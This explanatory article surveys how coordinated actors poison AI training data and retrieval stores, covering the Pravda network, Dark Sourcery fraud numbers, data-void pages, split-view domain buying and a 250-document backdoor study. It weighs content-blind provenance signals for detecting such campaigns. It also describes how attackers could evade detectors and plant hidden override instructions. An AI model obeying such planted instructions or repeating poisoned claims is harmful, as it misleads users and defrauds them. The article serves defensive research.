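# Detecting coordinated manipulation of AI inputs from provenance and metadata, without reading the content

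## What is coordinated manipulation of AI inputs, and why look for it without reading the text?

In coordinated manipulation of AI inputs, one operator or an organised group plants many items of text or data so that together they change what an AI system learns or says. AI inputs are the material a system trains on or looks up while answering, such as web crawls, document stores, search results and users' posts. Anyone can add material to most of these. The people who manipulate them include propagandists, such as those behind the pro-Russian Pravda network of news sites, and hobbyists. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group on data poisoning with 46,000 followers, and reports that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

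A defender can judge documents by what they say or by content-blind signals. These signals are evidence that a program can compute without interpreting the text, such as a document's date, publisher or links. Much of this evidence comes from provenance, the record of where a document came from, who published it, when, and how it changed along the way.

### How public text gets in

Developers of language models build their training corpora largely from crawls, in which one program downloads web pages in bulk and others extract and filter the text. An attacker can add text to a corpus by posting a comment under a blog post that is later crawled. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would survive extraction and filtering. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive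 from which several open corpora draw nearly all their documents, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In their own copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with test text and ran the usual processing. Extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Multiplying the three rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) suggests that an attacker could get a comment into the corpus through about 0.13% of crawled documents. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open corpus (0.067%). The estimate may be high, since some sites block automated comments in ways that a saved page does not show.

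Manipulated text that gets into training data does not always have much effect. Graf and colleagues also trained small models on data in which 0.1% of the tokens (word fragments) favoured one company over a rival. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured that company in 71.5% of comparisons, up from 52.5%. After instruction tuning, which turns a raw model into an assistant, the figure was 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model.

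Retrieval is the faster route. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives documents fetched for the question and answers from them. The fetching often relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The system computes an embedding for the question and puts the stored documents with the nearest embeddings, say the top ten, into the model's prompt.

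In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, BBC reporter Germain describes spending 20 minutes on a page for his personal website that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited a championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the claim. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted that Google's search data for the subject was a flat line, meaning hardly anybody had looked it up. Germain had found a data void, a question on which people have published so little that a few planted pages can supply the answer. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports a test that fits this explanation. Researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite, and four tools cited it within a week. The tools mostly did not pick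 up the researchers' posts on other topics.

Where honest documents already exist, an attacker has to plant multiple documents to crowd them out. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, built a store of 100,000 documents with a filter on new uploads, then added ten planted documents for each target question. The planted documents passed the filter and took all ten places in the model's prompt. The model then repeated the planted claim for 88% of the target questions, compared with none when no documents were planted.

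Ten such documents from one account in one afternoon would look odd. An attacker can instead publish them through Sybils, identities that appear independent but belong to the same operator. The defender can notice this at admission time, when a document enters the store, or at retrieval time, when the system fetches it for a question.

### Four signals

Arrival timing is the pattern of when documents appear. The defender compares it with a null model, a statistical description of how independent sources would behave, and looks for bursts or rhythms that such sources would rarely produce.

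Source reputation is the standing and track record of whoever published the document. RAND's *Data Provenance*, a security guide, lists citation counts and institutional affiliation among the usable measures of reputation.

Cross-referencing means checking which sources agree and whether they reached the claim separately. Ten articles that rewrite one press release should count once, because they share a single evidence root (the original observation or source that the reports are based on).

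Embedding clustering uses the positions of documents relative to one another. Planted passages that support one claim in different words tend to be close together. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) describes a detector that uses this tendency by grouping the passages retrieved for a question by similarity. An older method, searching for documents far from all the others, would fail here because the planted passages lie among the relevant material.

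These signals depend on the content to different degrees. A program can compare timestamps and look up a publisher's reputation without opening any documents, although somebody presumably read the publisher's earlier work to form that reputation. Cross-referencing requires at least knowing that two documents make the same claim. Clustering uses embeddings, which a model computes from the full text, so people can reasonably dispute whether it is content-blind.

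### Why reading is not enough

Fluent machine-written text looks normal, sometimes more normal than human-written text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined Poison Fountain, a service that feeds AI crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. Human annotators found defects in 66.5% of the code they audited. The curation rules of StarCoder2, an open code model, still kept 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub.

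Prose gave a similar result on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Some filters use it to discard gibberish. Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for real web text, so such a filter would be more likely to keep the poison than real web text. Other filters discarded much of the poison, and three text pipelines kept between 0.1% and 50.8% of it. But these filters removed it because it resembled technical documentation, and the rule that made most of the removals discards genuine documentation even more often.

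A language model could do the reading instead. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the annotators' checklist, and the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The humans agreed with one another at 0.92. Stronger models will probably narrow that gap for code, which a checker can run. Plain factual claims are harder because even a skilled model may not have the facts to check them against. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted simple false statements in an AI assistant's stored memory, for example that a user had 15 Spotify playlists when the true number was 20. A four-stage content screen rejected none of the 360 statements. They made up 1.2% of the store, and the assistant's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. To catch the playlist error, the screen would have needed the correct number already. For public facts a checker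 can search the web, but an attacker may have planted the same claim there, and in a data void the search will return little else.

A text can also manipulate the model evaluating it. The model must take the text as input, and the text may contain instructions to the model, such as to ignore whatever it was told before. Karunanidhi's screen did much better against this kind of attack, catching 83% of hidden instructions, but it still missed about one in six. A program that only compares timestamps is not vulnerable to such instructions because it never reads the text.

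A content-blind test also has a political advantage. Anyone who removes documents for their content must decide which claims are acceptable, and disputed opinions have no authoritative answer to check against. A rule against one operator posing as fifty people applies equally to every cause. Its effects may still be uneven, since some honest movements coordinate far more than others.

Finally, records can locate planted material that text matching would miss. Poison Fountain writes a new response to every request, so there is no fixed text to search for. Zhang and colleagues found 14 of its documents in Common Crawl by looking up the service's known address in the crawl's index.

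### Services that cannot read messages

Messaging companies faced this problem earlier because end-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, surveyed online services between April and June 2021 and received usable answers from 13 people at 11 organisations, including WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and the Wikimedia Foundation. She calls a technique content-dependent if it requires the provider to be able to access users' content at will, and content-oblivious if it does not.

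Nine of the 13 respondents said their service used metadata against abuse. All nine services used it against spam and bots, and five used it against misinformation. All nine looked at IP addresses, account names and how often an account acted. Pfefferkorn also asked which technique each service found most useful against each kind of abuse, but some respondents did not know or would not say.

| Kind of abuse | Automated content scanning | Metadata | User reports |
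|---|---|---|---|
| Bots and inauthentic behaviour | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Child sexual abuse imagery | 7 | 0 | 2 |

Metadata compared well with content scanning for the kinds of abuse where coordination matters. No respondent ranked it first for child sexual abuse imagery, but eight of the nine services that used metadata also applied it there. User reports did best overall, but they are content-oblivious only in the narrow sense that the provider hasn't searched the message, since a person has read it and complained. The sample is tiny, self-reported and drawn largely from the researchers' own contacts, and the survey never defined "most useful". Pfefferkorn adds that the line between content and metadata depends on context. For example, a picture is content when sent in a message but metadata when used as an avatar.

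WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019) describes one such system. The company had 1.5 billion monthly users and was banning over two million accounts a month for bulk or automated behaviour. It checked accounts at three points. At registration, it looked for a history of abuse from similar phone numbers or the same computer network. Roughly 20% of bans happened at this stage, before the account could send anything. While accounts were active, it monitored how fast they sent messages, since an account that tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds five minutes after registering is almost certainly abusive. It also looked for accounts that kept sending messages without ever triggering the "typing" indicator, which spammers' software may be unable to fake. The last check came when other users blocked or reported an account. Over 75% of the banned accounts had no recent user report against them, so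 WhatsApp was detecting most of them from behavioural signals without waiting for a report.

The paper describes cases where legitimate and abusive activity look alike. A new account that messages dozens of strangers may belong to a spammer or to someone announcing a new phone number, and WhatsApp used the registration history to tell them apart. People can also organise false reports to get a victim banned, so the company weighed how the reporter and the reported account were connected.

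How far this carries over to AI inputs depends on how much the defender can control and observe. WhatsApp controls registration, requires a phone number for each account, which costs money to obtain in bulk, and observes every account second by second. A company that crawls the web has only a page, a domain name and a date that the publisher may have made up. The operator of a forum or a document store with user accounts is somewhere in between.

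### Counting hits and mistakes

Two million bans a month is a count of flags, which doesn't show how many were correct or how many abusers remained. Finding that out requires three further measures. Suppose a document store receives 1,000 new documents, of which 20 are planted, and a detector flags 25 documents, of which 15 are planted and 10 are innocent.

- Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags. Here it is 15 of 20, or 75%.
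- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent items that it flags: 10 of 980, or about 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are real attacks: 15 of 25, or 60%.

Precision depends on how common attacks are, so the same detector would have lower precision in a store where almost everything is honest. WhatsApp published none of the three. It called mistaken bans rare but gave no figure.

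### What a content-blind detector misses

No test for coordination would flag Germain's hot-dog page. It was one document, by one author under his own name, with no burst of activity around it and no collaborators to link it to. Checking the source's reputation might have helped a little, since a personal website is weak authority for a world ranking. Lone documents can also do harm outside data voids. Pathak and Sharma found that for 50.6% of 10,200 test questions, a single planted document could pass their upload filter and reach the top ten.

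Honest crowds cause the opposite error, false alarms. After an earthquake, hundreds of outlets publish the same facts within the hour, many from the same agency copy. A learned society may upload forty papers on a neglected disease in one go. Pathak and Sharma built a hard version of this case, in which batches of real documents occupied the same region of embedding space as the attack. Their best admission-time classifier caught 4.2% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, where random flagging would catch 1%. A detector working at retrieval time caught all of them at the same false-positive rate, because it could also use data on which questions retrieved each batch. Many different questions retrieve a genuine batch, while almost nothing except the target question retrieves a planted one.

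That result holds for an attacker who doesn't try to avoid the detector. An adaptive attacker, who knows how the detector works and changes behaviour to avoid it, could plant the documents slowly enough that they no longer count as recent, though this would delay the attack. The attacker could also send fake questions to simulate demand.

Relying more heavily on provenance can also exclude correct information. Karunanidhi's system ranked memories partly by the channel they arrived through, which doesn't show whether they are true. With a heavy enough penalty on untrusted channels, the defence raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a test where most untrusted material was harmless. In another test, where the correct answers arrived through untrusted channels, the ranking excluded the relevant evidence for all 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%.

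## What do real campaigns look like, and what traces do they leave?

The best-documented campaign is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. *PORTAL KOMBAT* (2024), a report by VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, exposed the network and counted 193 sites. The five newest opened in the summer of 2023 and targeted Western countries. They published 152,464 articles in less than three months, or about 1,700 a day.

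By April 2025 the network had published more than 3.7 million articles, about 5,600 a day since those five sites opened. The count comes from *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers*, by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which worked with the Finnish company CheckFirst. CheckFirst has since collected more than 15 million articles from 88 websites in 47 languages.

The operators use software to copy all of their material from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and local official sites. The software also translates the text, and once rendered the name of the French foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "The Column". In DFRLab's data, the most common source is the state news agency TASS, with 136,000 articles, and a single French-language Telegram channel supplied another 53,600. The French site named its source at the bottom of each article, so a program could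 trace thousands of pages to a few original sources without assessing the pages' claims.

Few people visit the sites. In November 2023 the five Western ones averaged about 31,000 visits each, or about three per article if they were still publishing at the summer's rate. The French site's Telegram channel had 119 subscribers.

This mismatch is one reason to suspect that the real audience is machines, and DFRLab is almost certain that the network is meant to influence language models. But other explanations are possible. The oldest sites date from 2013, long before chatbots, and an operator whose funding depends on volume would also publish articles that nobody reads.

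### How investigators tied the sites together

VIGINUM started with the site aimed at France. Four other sites had similar names and the same page code and outgoing links, and all five used the same IP address, on a server in Russia. The operator had registered four of them on the same day.

The Pravda sites had a similar layout to some sites VIGINUM already knew, named after Ukrainian cities. VIGINUM identified 41 of these by a distinctive string in their page code. They had the same favicon (the small icon in a browser tab) as the Pravda sites, and their IP addresses were in the same block. VIGINUM then used the Pravda sites' addresses to find 147 more sites, which brought the total to 193. None of these steps depended on what the articles said.

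DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) linked the operation to an IT company in Crimea, which CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* identifies as TigerWeb. The sites are also linked by tags that tell search engines where to find a page in other languages. DFRLab mapped these tags and found clusters of French-language, German-language and Balkan sites.

Honest publishers leave all of these traces too. A regional newspaper group may run forty titles from one server with one template, and any multilingual site may use language tags. Shared infrastructure is therefore evidence of a common operator, but not of deception. The Pravda sites were also easy to connect, since an operator who names sites pravda-fr and pravda-de isn't trying hard to make them look independent. VIGINUM's success is therefore weak evidence of how well the same methods would work against a careful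 operator.

Posting times also left traces. Over the study period, the French Telegram channel posted at every hour of the day but never more than nine times in an hour, and the English channel exceeded nine only twice. This suggests that a program limited the posting rate. Both channels slowed down between 1am and 6am, perhaps because the people whose posts they copied were asleep.

DFRLab also found surges around news events, such as the arrest of Telegram's chief executive in France in August 2024, but honest newsrooms publish more on such days too. New Pravda domains appeared in waves, including one in April 2024, before the European Parliament elections.

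Other people also spread some of the material under their own names. VIGINUM saw a Wikipedia user add two articles from the French site to a page about the Red Sea, one day after the page was created. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia contributors have steadily cited the network. A developer who blocks every Pravda domain could still take in the network's claims from Wikipedia, where they benefit from Wikipedia's reputation.

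The approach is also used outside Russia's wars. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, October 2026) describes a coordinated network of fake local news sites across 14 US states. Researchers believe its purpose is to make chatbots favour certain candidates.

### What reached the training data

In April 2026, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* reported an audit of the Common Crawl archive. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site makes collection easy by publishing a sitemap, a list of its pages for crawlers to follow.

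The audit doesn't establish DFRLab's prediction that this material "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles were in one release, they would make up 0.002% of it. Graf and colleagues used a far larger share, 0.1% of tokens, and most of the effect on their largest model disappeared after instruction tuning. An effect is more plausible on narrow subjects, where Pravda articles may be much of what exists in English, or in languages with less training text.

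DFRLab used a text-completion test to check what a model had memorised. It gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it continued with the original text. The model was Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta that has had no instruction tuning. Instruction tuning can hide what a model has memorised. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so DFRLab could not properly test it for Pravda text.

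It tested other material instead:

- **RT.** The Russian state outlet published an article in January 2023 that promoted a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year, and the model reproduced it almost word for word.
- **Doppelgänger.** This Russian operation is best known for imitating Western newspapers at lookalike web addresses. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from its news site RRN during 2023, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of the site's content.
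- **Glassbridge.** This is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media content through sites that look like independent news outlets. Their pages load the article text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's bot doesn't run. The archived pages that DFRLab checked contained no article text, and the model reproduced none of it.

Glassbridge sites also carry paid press releases that load without JavaScript. In one, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN announced a documentary about the Iraq War, and the model completed that release almost verbatim. It also recalled phone numbers from announcements by firms linked to Glassbridge.

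The Doppelgänger result is hard to interpret, because the test can confirm that a model was trained on a text but can't rule it out. Models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and they can learn a claim from articles they can't reproduce. DFRLab takes the result as evidence that material in Common Crawl doesn't always get into a model. Meta does filter its data, so it may have removed the articles before training.

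The audit shows that the number of pages a campaign publishes is a poor guide to how much of its content a model learns, because page design, repetition and the developer's filters also matter.

### How often do chatbots repeat it?

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*) reported a much lower rate of 5%. On 22 April 2025 the researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, and 21 of the 416 answers they collected supported a false claim.

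The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot. Only four of those answers used the links to support a false claim. Most of the others expressed some doubt about the claims, but about a third of them presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

The prompts explain part of the gap between the two audits. Alyukov and colleagues used three kinds, and each prompt produced 32 answers:

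| Prompts | Answers | Answers citing Pravda sites |
|---|---|---|
| Three on broad claims that major news outlets had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Five from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five on obscure details found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

They also say that NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or coding rules, used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and failed to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. Their own audit was small. It put 13 questions to chatbots on one day, and newer models have since replaced those chatbots. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often ordinary users see Pravda's claims, since that depends on what they ask.

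Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the citations better than "LLM grooming", the deliberate flooding of the web to influence models. They argue that successful grooming should have produced Pravda links for all kinds of prompts, but the links appeared where a question closely matched a Pravda story and reliable coverage was missing.

This is good evidence that Pravda hasn't changed what chatbots say about the war in general. It's weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because an operator who publishes thousands of articles on obscure subjects will fill many voids, whether or not they intend to. In 2023, VIGINUM found that the French site reached the top of Google's results only for very specific queries. The audit also came too early to show much about Pravda's effect on models trained on Common Crawl, which had held just 37 of the English site's articles five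 months earlier.

### One page can be enough

Filling a data void does not require a network. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), Guerra, Jobe and colleagues invented 56 topics and published one AI-written page about each. One page claimed that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. The team then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in neutral, excited and sceptical tones.

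The planted page appeared in 156 of the 504 answers (31%). In 144 of these, the tool used the page's content and linked to it. Only about a quarter of the answers that used planted content included a warning or expressed doubt. Sceptical questions drew more warnings but did not significantly reduce how often the page appeared.

The site that hosted the page mattered most. The table gives the share of answers in which each tool used, cited or listed the planted page.

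| Where the page was | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain over six years old, indexed automatically | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New site, submitted to Google by hand | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New site, left for search engines to find | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Google indexed the pages in the first two groups within 48 hours, and AI companies' crawlers had visited the old domain by day 10. The team measured on day 25, once the answers were fairly stable, so its figures don't show when the first citations appeared. In the test Southern described, citations appeared within a week, which suggests they can come sooner than day 25.

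The kind of void made a significant difference, but subject area overall did not. False claims attached to a recent event did best. Conspiracy-style questions, such as why governments were using 5G towers to move people to the countryside, did worst, and the researchers suspect that such wording makes the models more cautious. A page tied to the Epstein files, which the press had covered heavily, appeared in only one of nine answers.

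In a preliminary analysis, Guerra and colleagues compared 894 pages that ChatGPT had retrieved with 4,153 relevant pages that it had not. After adjusting for 14 other features, pages with a clearly named author or organisation, a date and contact details had slightly lower odds of being retrieved (an odds ratio of 0.88, where 1 means no difference). An honest publisher therefore gains no retrieval advantage from documenting a page's provenance well.

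As with Germain's hot-dog page, a test for coordination would find nothing here. The remaining signals are the site's age and the answer's complete dependence on a single source. A chatbot could check both at retrieval time. An attacker could remove the second signal by planting supporting pages elsewhere, but this would require more hosts and create links between documents that a detector could find. Guerra and colleagues left multi-page attacks for future work and regard their success rate as a lower bound.

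### Two hundred and fifty documents

A small number of documents can also matter in training. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The study's main experiment tested something narrower than the claim DFRLab cites it to support, which is that so few documents can compromise a large model's answers.

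Each poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, a rare trigger phrase and a run of random tokens. Models trained on these documents produced gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. The researchers tested models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest, but 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every size. The attack did not work reliably with 100.

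The study did not test whether 250 documents can make a model assert a falsehood in reply to an ordinary question. That is probably harder, because on a well-covered subject thousands of legitimate documents would counteract the poisoned ones. No legitimate document contains the trigger phrase, so the poisoned documents have no competition in the training data, like a page in a data void.

Still, the result is a problem for detectors that rely on volume. The five Western Pravda sites published 250 articles about every three and a half hours. An attacker who spread the same number over a year and across many hosts would publish less than one a day, and a threshold low enough to catch that rate would also flag most active blogs.

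Detection is even harder because poisoned pages are rare. Suppose a crawl of 2 billion pages contains 250 poisoned ones, and a detector catches all of them with a false-positive rate of only 0.01%. It would also flag about 200,000 innocent pages, so only about 0.1% of the flagged pages would be poisoned. A developer might accept discarding them all, since they are a tiny part of the crawl. But nobody could check them all by hand, and the flags alone would not show that an attack had taken place.

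### Fraud by phone number

Criminals plant documents to make money. In September 2026 the Israeli security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz described one such campaign, which they call Dark Sourcery. According to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (*Израильские эксперты*, 2026), the fraudsters publish posts, PDF files, reviews and fake support pages that give false contact details for well-known companies. Someone who asks ChatGPT or Google's AI how to change a flight may get the number of a fake call centre. The operator there offers to help, then asks for card details or charges far more than the airline would.

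The researchers' system found attacks on 374 brands, including Lufthansa, Airbnb and Wells Fargo. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), thousands of new posts appear every day on government and university websites and on social networks. Archived copies still supply the false numbers after a site removes the original. The 374 figure counts targeted brands and doesn't measure how often a chatbot gave out a false number or how many people lost money.

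Checking the host's reputation would work poorly here, because the fraudsters exploit the reputations of universities and governments. Simple cross-referencing could even help them. Lasker notes that people trust a number more when several sources appear to confirm it, and in this campaign the same fraudsters may be behind all of those sources.

The planted phone numbers offer more promising traces. They contain emojis and unusual Unicode characters, which, according to Globes, are there to get past filters. Genuine companies rarely write their numbers that way, so a program could treat the odd characters as a warning sign. A fraudster also has to publish a number that the call centre will answer. If posts about an airline and a bank on unrelated sites give the same number, one operator probably wrote both. Extracting phone numbers requires opening the document, but no more interpretation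 than extracting links.

This kind of fraud is also easier to check than propaganda because the company's own website lists the correct number. A chatbot could accept contact details only from that site, and the researchers advise users to check the site themselves.

Google told the researchers that misleading AI answers fell outside its vulnerability reporting programme. OpenAI closed their report because the results were not reproducible, as a chatbot's answers vary between queries. Evidence about the planted documents avoids that difficulty because their hosts, dates and phone numbers stay the same whatever the chatbot answers.

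### The traces side by side

Investigators caught all the real campaigns in this table, so the table probably overstates how many traces a typical operator leaves. Volunteer poisoning groups, for instance, may share a forum but no servers. The last two rows are experiments, which show how few traces an attack can leave.

| Campaign or experiment | What the operators planted | Content-blind traces |
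|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Over 15 million copied articles | Shared IP addresses, favicon, page code and registration dates; posting at all hours with a fixed hourly limit; few visitors; the same sources again and again |
| Doppelgänger | A news site with nearly 10,000 pages in Common Crawl, and imitation newspaper sites | Lookalike web addresses; a known domain that a developer can look up in the crawl's index |
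| Glassbridge | State media content and paid press releases | Sites run by connected public relations firms; a page template that leaves archived articles empty |
| Dark Sourcery | Fake support pages and posts aimed at 374 brands | Customer service numbers on unrelated university and government sites; odd characters in the numbers; thousands of new posts a day |
| Data-void experiment | One page for each of 56 invented topics | A single source for each topic; in some cases a new site |
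| Backdoor experiment | 250 documents | None to examine, because the researchers put the documents straight into the training data, with no publisher or posting date |

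## Which records of origin and date exist, and can they be forged?

VIGINUM linked the Pravda sites through their IP addresses, page code and registration dates. A developer can run the same checks on a training set only if those records are still available, and many are lost between the web page and the model. How easily a publisher can forge a record depends on who wrote it. A publisher can put any date on its own page, but can't easily change someone else's record of when they first saw that page.

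### What a crawler writes down

On 4 December 2013, Common Crawl's crawler fetched a page of posts tagged "NBA" from an Orlando radio station's website. *Navigating the WARC file format* (Merity, 2014) reproduces the resulting record, which has two parts before the page itself.

The crawler wrote the first part, which records the address it requested, the time, the IP address of the server that answered, and two digests. A digest, or hash, is a short string computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different string. The station's server wrote the second part, the HTTP headers, which list its software, the time on its clock, and a joke inviting programmers to apply for a job. A publisher can put anything in the headers or in the page that follows, including the page's stated author and publication date.

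Common Crawl releases this material in three forms. WARC files hold the full record. WAT files hold metadata, including the headers and the page's links. WET files hold the extracted text, along with the address, the crawl time, a digest and a pointer to the full record. A developer who starts from WET files has no IP addresses, links or page code to compare.

Common Crawl's *URL Index*, which makes the archive searchable, lists each capture's fetch time, host name and digest, but has no field for a publication date, IP address or certificate. Looking up when a domain first appeared is cheap, since searching an entire monthly crawl cost at most about $1.50 in September 2025.

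A defender has to look up two other useful records separately, because the crawler doesn't collect them. Domain registries record each name's registration date. Public append-only logs list the certificates that certificate authorities issue to websites for encrypted connections.

### What filtering throws away

Developers then clean the crawl, usually starting with the removal of duplicates. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a corpus built from twelve years of Common Crawl. Keeping one copy of each identical text cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Many of the discarded copies were probably the same page crawled again in a later year. Others may have been one article published on many sites, which is a trace of coordination. Developers lose that trace if they don't record where the discarded copies appeared.

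Developers can avoid some of this loss. One dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, keeps a duplicate count for each document and the size of its cluster of near-duplicates. These numbers show how often a text appeared, but not where it appeared.

Training sets vary in which records they keep besides the text. Hugging Face's *fineweb edu*, a collection of educational web pages, gives each document's address, the name of the crawl and the path to the original WARC file. The date column is empty for its 2013 crawl, but a developer could follow the path to the full record and recover the date and the IP address. A developer can't do this with a corpus that has been reduced to plain text. *MAPLE* (2026) notes that such a corpus also loses the country domains and outlet names in web addresses.

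Developers also have a reason besides security to keep web addresses, since adding them to the training text can speed up pre-training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting the domain name before each document for the first 90% of training, then leaving it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it.

A retrieval index keeps only the fields that its operator chose to attach to each passage. RAND lists document metadata, hashes and digital signatures among the ways to validate documents, but gives no figures on how many operators use them. An operator who runs the store can at least log the arrival time and the uploading account in a log that uploaders cannot edit.

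| Record | Who writes it | How a publisher could mislead a defender | Where it usually gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated date and author | Publisher | Type in something false | Text extraction, unless they are in the main text |
| HTTP headers, links and page code | Publisher | Change the site's software or template | WET files |
| Web address | Publisher chooses it, crawler records it | Use many domains, or somebody else's site | Plain-text corpora |
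| Crawl time | Crawler | Publish early and change the page later | Some training sets |
| Server's IP address | Crawler | Use a hosting service that many sites share | WET files |
| Digest of the page | Crawler | Change a few characters in each copy | Many training sets |
| Domain registration date | Registry | Buy an old domain | Not part of the crawl |
| Certificate log entry | Certificate authority and log operator | Obtain a certificate long before the attack | Not part of the crawl |

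### Which dates can an attacker fake?

An attacker can backdate a page for free, but would have to alter an archive that somebody else holds to backdate a crawl record, or corrupt a log that outsiders monitor to backdate a certificate entry. An attacker can still prepare early by setting up a site and letting it age, which takes time, or buy an older domain, which takes money.

A first-crawl date proves that something existed at an address by that day, but not that it had just been published. The sitemap of the English-language Pravda site contains articles going back to 2023, but DFRLab found that Common Crawl had archived hardly any of them by November 2024, when its crawler began collecting the site much faster. A detector that treated crawl times as publication times would find a huge burst of publishing, caused partly by a change in the crawler's behaviour. The same error could make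 a small, legitimate site look like a new operation on the day a crawler first found it.

The date also applies to the address, not the current text, because the publisher may have rewritten the page. To show that a text is old, a defender needs an old capture with the same digest. A different digest proves little, because a new advert or visitor counter can change it. A match isn't perfect evidence either, because Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index* uses SHA-1, an old hash function for which an attacker can, with considerable computation, prepare two different files with the same digest.

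These records are most useful when they conflict. If an article is dated 2019 but its domain has no registration, certificate or capture before 2026, the date is suspect. The conflict may still have an innocent explanation, such as a newspaper moving its archive to a new domain.

### Pages that change after somebody lists them

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes split-view poisoning, an attack that exploits the gap between checking a page and using it. Large image datasets were often lists of web addresses with captions, because storing billions of images was expensive and raised copyright and privacy problems. Anyone who wanted the dataset had to download the images, perhaps years after the maintainer compiled the list. By then some of the domains had expired, and whoever bought one could serve different images from the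 listed addresses.

The researchers examined ten datasets. Expired domains hosted between 0.3% and 1.5% of the images in the newer ones, and 6.5% in PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets for $60 a year, which is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.01% and 0.61% of a dataset, according to the paper's table (0.02% to 0.79% in its text).

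To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the team bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They served no images, and tested the harm on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and the trained model gave the chosen wrong label for 60% of the target images. In a second test, they made a safety filter flag harmless images as sexual content for 90% of the targets.

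Carlini and colleagues also looked for real attacks, using a test that doesn't require reading the content and would suit other kinds of data. They searched for domains whose images had changed and whose registration records showed a new owner. In CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images, one domain matched, and it belonged to a speculator who was showing adverts. They found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M. Changed images alone would have been a useless signal there, because about 175 million of the dataset's 408 million images had changed within months of its release.

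In the proposed defence, the maintainer publishes a SHA-256 hash of each image, and the downloader discards any image that doesn't match. This stops the attack completely but also removes a lot of good data. Of CC3M's original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched, because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest. A perceptual hash, which tolerates such changes, would keep more images, but an attacker can craft an image to fool it.

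Only six of the ten datasets added hashes, and the researchers added an optional check to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release had no hashes. Published hashes may also go unchecked. Two older datasets already had them, but for each dataset, only one of the six most popular download scripts verified them.

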